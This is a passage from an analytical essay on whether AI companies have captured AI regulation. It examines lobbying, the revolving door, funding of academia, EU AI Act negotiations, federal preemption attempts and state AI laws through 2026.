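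Disclosure has had mixed results. Federal filings let reporters trace most of the super PAC money within weeks, and opponents could then use that information in advertisements, but publicity did not stop the donors from giving. The Campaign Legal Center wants stronger transparency rules and better enforcement of the ban on coordination, but argues that a real solution would require overturning the legal framework that permits unlimited spending, which the Supreme Court extended in *Citizens United* in 2010. Wei and colleagues also warn that targeted measures may face legal barriers.

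### Hiring from government

The revolving door is the movement of staff between government and the industry it regulates. Two experts independently raised the case of Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry. O then co-founded the French AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. The reversal is striking, but the case is European. Founders also have strong reasons to oppose costly rules even if they never worked in government, and having worked there mainly helps them reach the people who write the rules.

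The main American example is a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who became a public policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings on AI policy. The aide's move may have helped, but Microsoft was also one of the most important AI companies and might have had two seats anyway.

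Companies can influence government staffing by funding positions as well as by hiring officials away. An academic who had worked on AI in several sectors said that some government roles have no public funding or depend on outside money, which companies can provide. Some of this money pays for congressional staff with technical backgrounds. A company may simply want competent rules, since badly designed ones are bad for business. A former congressional staffer said that more technical expertise sometimes makes offices less likely to choose "the most extreme" forms of regulation. This could be because the staff protect their sponsors or because they recognize unworkable proposals.

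The experts disagreed about how much the revolving door matters. Several described it as common in Congress, and many AI companies had hired lobbying firms that employed former congressional staff. A US think-tank executive and an economist at another think tank said it was not a major issue at the time. The disagreement is partly about timing, because others expected the problem to grow once the United States had rules to enforce. One predicted that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be "highly sought after", and that hiring could reach the scale of the defense sector. An executive at an advocacy group compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were independent of the industry.

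Wei and colleagues recommend stricter, better-enforced limits on what officials may do after leaving government. Ethics offices often know too little about AI companies to judge whether a job creates a conflict of interest, so they may need more money and training. Strict limits could discourage technical experts from working in government, whereas higher salaries and better working conditions would give officials less reason to leave.

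### Researchers, journalists and auditors

Academia came up in 10 interviews, more than any other channel of indirect capture, which runs through people and bodies outside government. Companies fund laboratories and research centers, which can affect what researchers choose to study. They also control much of the computing power needed to study large models. A leader at a US think tank said that dependence on a company's infrastructure can lead to research that is useful to that company instead of purely exploratory work.

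Companies can gain influence without changing anyone's mind. The former congressional staffer said that companies support people who already agree with them, for example through advisory boards, professorships or money that frees academics from teaching. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers sincerely think that AI needs little regulation, and companies fund only those 20. They will have more time to write and more chances to meet officials, so a legislator may come to think their view is much more common than it is. A review that looked only for biased studies would miss this, because all 20 could be honest and independent.

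Even the industry's critics often have ties to it. An AI ethics researcher recalled asking a small group at FAccT, a conference on the social effects of AI, how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind. A large percentage had, although the group was very critical of corporate influence. The anecdote is weak evidence, since the group was small and an affiliation can be anything from a summer internship to years of employment.

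In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) explain why such ties matter for policy. They argue that demanding a very high standard of evidence before regulating can lead governments to neglect some risks, partly because industry is closely involved in producing the evidence. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies once used similar demands to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues want early regulation to help produce evidence, and do not conclude that governments should ignore it.

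Media capture came up in seven interviews. Companies pay for sponsored articles and host events with news organizations, and journalists may defer to prominent executives or depend on them for access. But two interviewees who had worked in Congress said some outlets are "super anti-tech". Critical coverage is prominent enough that companies probably don't control the press as a whole, though they may still get favorable treatment from particular outlets.

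Private bodies can have more influence than their low profile suggests, because a law may leave them to decide what compliance means. If a statute requires a "safe" system and a standards body defines the tests, whoever controls the tests decides much of what the law requires. Industry can afford to send more people to standards meetings. Auditors may depend financially on the companies they assess, and a policy analyst noted that auditors and these companies attend many of the same events.

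Companies also appeal to the public directly. One expert mentioned a trade association's $25 million advertising campaign about beneficial uses of AI. Another worried that AI companies might copy Uber, which sent its users messages asking them to oppose regulation. Interviewees could not say how well such methods worked. These methods had clearly not made the industry's projects popular by 2026. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. Opposition might have been higher without the advertising, but companies would have had little public support to use against regulation.

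Wei and colleagues emphasize independent funding and careers outside industry for academia and auditors. Publicly funded computing resources would let academics study large models without a company's permission. These measures would probably do more than disclosure, which only reveals who took industry money, because they give researchers an alternative to it. They are also expensive. Governments can cut research that embarrasses them, and philanthropic funders have their own views about AI, so researchers would be safest with several kinds of funder.

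## Whether AI policy has been captured

Most of the experts Wei interviewed in early 2024 did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence companies already had. Wei and colleagues warn readers not to conclude from the study that capture has happened or is inevitable. They also do not predict what would happen once the United States had rules to enforce.

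Congress had passed no law on general-purpose AI at the time, so there was very little policy to judge. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether companies blocked a bill or legislators never got around to writing one.

Whether one concludes that AI policy has been captured also depends on how one ranks the experts' 14 goals for regulation, which include innovation as well as preventing harm. Suppose lobbyists defeat a rule that would have delayed every new model by a month for testing. People who care mostly about preventing harm will think the public lost, but those who care mostly about innovation will think it gained. Even damning evidence about the lobbying would not give the second group reason to call this capture, because they don't think the public was harmed.

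A mistaken accusation of regulatory capture can also do damage. Wei and colleagues cite research by Adler (2021) on Boston, where talk of capture helped legitimize deregulating the ride-for-hire industry. A company that wants to get rid of a rule can claim that its rivals wrote it. If officials believe this and drop a rule that protected the public, the result is itself regulatory capture.

### Weak rules and protective rules

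Most interviewees feared that capture would leave regulation too weak or prevent it altogether. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, a law that left the industry to regulate itself, and weak requirements in binding law. Such requirements may be hard to strengthen, since a legislature that has just passed an AI law is unlikely to return to the subject soon.

A few interviewees also worried about enforcement. Grantmakers at a technology-focused foundation recalled that Facebook had enabled racially targeted housing advertisements. They said technology companies had broken some rules for up to ten years because enforcers did not understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to act. An economist at a US think tank thought AI companies might copy Uber, which disrupted taxi regulation until the authorities had to legalize the service.

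Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted that this was happening. One, a US think-tank executive, said that AI developers were not trying to protect a market position because they had yet to commercialize their products successfully. This reason is out of date, because the leading developers now have large businesses to protect. The other, an economist, said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model cost a billion dollars. That applies to companies that want to train the most advanced models, but not to startups that build smaller ones, for which compliance could be a serious cost.

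There is more reason to worry about protective rules than these three interviews suggest, even without a conspiracy. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson points out that the benefits of a badly designed rule go to a few large companies while the costs are spread thinly over everyone else, so the companies have much more reason to fight over the details. Dickinson would rather rely on general law, such as liability for harm and fraud, which existed long before any AI company could influence it.

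Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, describes how rules can come to burden small firms even if nobody intends it. Many proposals regulate models above a fixed technical threshold, such as an amount of computing power. As the technology advances, smaller firms cross the threshold and may be unable to comply. Ball also opposes a single central regulator, partly for reasons of political economy, and proposes instead that the government authorize competing private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

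Ball is right about fixed thresholds, but legislators can add a test of company size. California and New York reserve the heaviest duties in their AI laws for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which exempts any ordinary startup. This is close to Ball's recommendation to regulate companies instead of models. Private certification is also vulnerable to capture, because developers could choose the most lenient certifier and certifiers would need customers. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but they would still need government officials who can tell a lenient certifier from an efficient one, and few officials have that much technical knowledge.

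A single law can also justify both fears. A law that required a lot of paperwork but no change to a dangerous model would burden small firms without protecting the public.

Companies sometimes ask for regulation, and the experts disagreed about why. A policy analyst thought some sincerely wanted to protect public health and safety. A think-tank leader agreed that some support was genuine but said more self-interested actors could co-opt it. According to the grantmakers, a large company may back a rule for political advantage when its competitors are doing something unpopular, for example with consumers' data. One way to tell these motives apart is to see whether a company supports rules that would cost it money, since supporting only rules it already meets is little evidence of sincerity.

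### Lobbying over the EU AI Act

The EU passed a broad AI law in 2024, which makes it possible to compare what companies wanted with what they got. A researcher at a European think tank told Wei that companies had tried to weaken the law by defining its open-source exemption broadly and by raising the computing threshold for advanced models so that fewer would qualify. Mistral's lobbying took place during the same negotiations.

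The final law gives open-source developers a limited exemption. They do not have to prepare some of the technical documentation that other developers must give regulators and customers, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of those models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The threshold in a leading US House bill is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, so the European rules cover more models. Companies therefore did not get the broadest exemption that some had sought. The narrower exemption may be good policy, since outsiders can inspect open models themselves.

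Industry may have done better since then. Birhane and colleagues report that the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies helped draft, grew weaker at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the law's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months. Industry had called for simplification, but the Commission also had a practical reason, because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. One of Wei's European interviewees suspected companies of deliberately slowing the standards bodies. If they did, they helped create the reason for the delay. The proposal left the main duties for general-purpose models in place.

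### Federal preemption of state laws

No expert in the 2024 study thought that companies were seeking capture through the structure of governance. But in the longer preprint, Wei and colleagues list the preemption of state laws by a worse federal policy as one such outcome, and preemption soon became a leading industry demand.

The first major attempt to preempt state enforcement of AI laws failed in July 2025, but Republicans were circulating new language by November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). The White House, Congress and the Federal Trade Commission have all made attempts since. None of these attempts had produced a statute by the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

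| Date | Attempt | Effect on state AI laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in a budget bill | Would have blocked them for ten years | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Justice Department task force challenges them; states with "onerous" laws lose some federal broadband money | Signed, but cannot itself repeal a state law |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Seeks a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Recommendation to Congress |
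| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Would freeze laws on AI development for three years | House Democrats rejected it |
| July 2026 | FTC policy statement | Asserts that federal rules override conflicting laws | Proposed |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Would bar new state duties on developers in three areas | Under revision to let stronger state laws stand |

Preemption is not harmful in itself. Wei and colleagues' list also includes the opposite problem, a lack of uniform rules that lets companies exploit the weakest. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Complying with many slightly different laws costs money and doesn't necessarily make anyone safer.

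Showing harm requires comparing the protections people lose with those they gain. The 2025 moratorium is the easiest to call harmful because it would have displaced state laws without adding federal safeguards. The June 2026 draft is harder to judge. It proposed a three-year freeze on state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), but it also required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). No state required such audits at the time, so the public might have gained more than it lost.

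CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions, and tax revenue does not measure the harm that state laws might prevent.

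If preemption passed, it would be harder still to show that industry caused it. Companies lobbied for preemption and their executives funded election campaigns to support it, but an administration that dislikes regulation and fears losing to China might have wanted it anyway. Good evidence would include bill text copied from a company's draft, or records of why officials changed their minds. Researchers could also compare legislators of the same party and similar views who had more or less contact with the industry. The Senate's 99–1 vote is good evidence that industry did not control Congress on this question in 2025.

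Colorado is a useful case for applying both parts of the definition. Its 2024 AI Act required companies that develop or use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to guard against discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law. Before any court had ruled, legislators replaced it with one based mainly on giving people notice, and Governor Jared Polis signed the new law in May 2026.

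The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. If these would have prevented discrimination at a reasonable cost, removing them hurt the public. But the original law never took effect, so there is no record of its results.

xAI's lawsuit is an identifiable channel of influence, since Wei and colleagues count court filings as a form of advocacy. However, the Justice Department is not an industry actor, and Polis had expressed reservations about the law when he signed it in 2024. If legislators would have rewritten the law even without the lawsuit, xAI did not cause the harm. Colorado may therefore be a case of capture, but proving it would require evidence of why legislators rewrote the law.

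The outlook for preemption changed after the 2026 elections. The FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would originally have barred new state duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it protects people more than the federal one. This would greatly reduce the risk of harm, but it would give companies less of the uniformity they want. Someone would have to decide whether a state law with faster incident reporting but no audits is more protective than the federal one.

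Democrats will control Congress from January, but as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, any law they pass must survive a presidential veto. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, hopes this will lead to light regulation. It could equally lead to no federal law, which would leave the state laws standing unless the administration defeats them in court.

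### The laws that states passed

Three states passed laws on advanced AI despite the campaign for preemption. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Connecticut also passed a broad AI law in 2026, which its governor signed after CCIA asked for a veto.

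These laws are strong evidence that industry can't stop every regulation it dislikes, but weaker evidence that it has had little effect, because companies also influence what a law contains. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual audits. SB 53 left the audits out, and Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI urged Newsom to let companies comply through federal or European commitments instead.

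New York legislators passed a version of the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. After the industry lobbied against it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that cut the maximum to $1 million, a trivial sum for the largest developers. OpenAI and Anthropic then expressed support for the law and called for a federal one. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president was a major donor to the super PAC network that opposed Alex Bores, the law's co-author.

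The weaker fines fit the pattern that most of the experts in Wei et al. feared. But they may not amount to capture if Hochul would have vetoed the stronger version for reasons other than industry pressure, because the amendments would then have given the public a law it would not otherwise have had. SB 1047 also had opponents outside the industry, including academics and Democratic members of Congress, so the companies were not solely responsible for its defeat. Illinois is the hardest case to reconcile with capture, because its legislators adopted the kind of audit requirement that California had dropped.

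### A harsher assessment

Birhane and colleagues want policymakers and the public to treat the capture of AI regulation as an emergency. They list 27 mechanisms in five categories, nearly twice as many as Wei and colleagues. They searched for these mechanisms in 100 news articles, 25 from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum and 75 from Reuters, published around the time of the EU AI Act negotiations and the international AI summits of 2023 to 2025. They found 249 instances, and all but 11 articles contained at least one.

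Much of the difference between the two studies comes from what they count. Birhane and colleagues also describe capture as industry benefiting at the public's expense, but they include influencing or undermining the bodies that oversee an industry. Their annotators labeled conduct that appeared in an article, without having to show that it had changed a policy or harmed the public. Disregard for existing laws was one of the most common labels. By Wei and colleagues' definition, however, a company's violation of copyright to train a model counts as capture only if officials allow it because of industry influence.

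The Reuters articles also cannot show how common capture is. The team chose them partly by searching titles for company names and words such as "antitrust", which favors stories about conflict between companies and governments. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture, which is hard to reconcile with calling it an emergency.

Two people labeled each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44 and none of the same for 35. This initial agreement is low, though Birhane and colleagues deserve credit for publishing it. The two labelers then discussed their differences and dropped labels when they could not agree that the evidence was sufficient.

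The news articles and interviews reveal different kinds of influence. Lobbying appeared in only 3% of the Reuters articles, but advocacy came up in most of the interviews. Reporters can easily cover a lawsuit or a chief executive's speech, but they rarely see a private meeting. News reports do, however, contain names and dates that readers can check, which are mostly missing from anonymous interviews.

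### General safeguards

Wei and colleagues draw several general safeguards from research on other industries. Watchdog organizations can monitor an agency and publicize favors to industry. Independent reviewers can examine the agency's rules, and a public advocate can argue for people who have no lobbyist. Agencies can also appoint advisory boards, but a board full of industry experts could become another channel of influence, and the European think-tank researcher warned that companies may be overrepresented on them.

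Independent review works best against a rule that is too strict or that favors particular firms, because reviewers have a text to examine. To address weak or missing rules, they would also need the power to question an agency's decision not to act.

Birhane and colleagues draw on campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries, including calls for binding rules on contact between officials and companies. The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because health officials can regulate cigarettes without much help from the manufacturers, while AI regulators need to know how companies train and test their models. Rules that put this contact on the record would suit AI better than rules that prevent it.

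Most of these safeguards apply to agencies, but legislatures and the White House have made most of the important decisions about AI in the United States so far. A public advocate would have been most useful in the negotiations over the RAISE Act, before the governor and legislators agreed to the lower fines.
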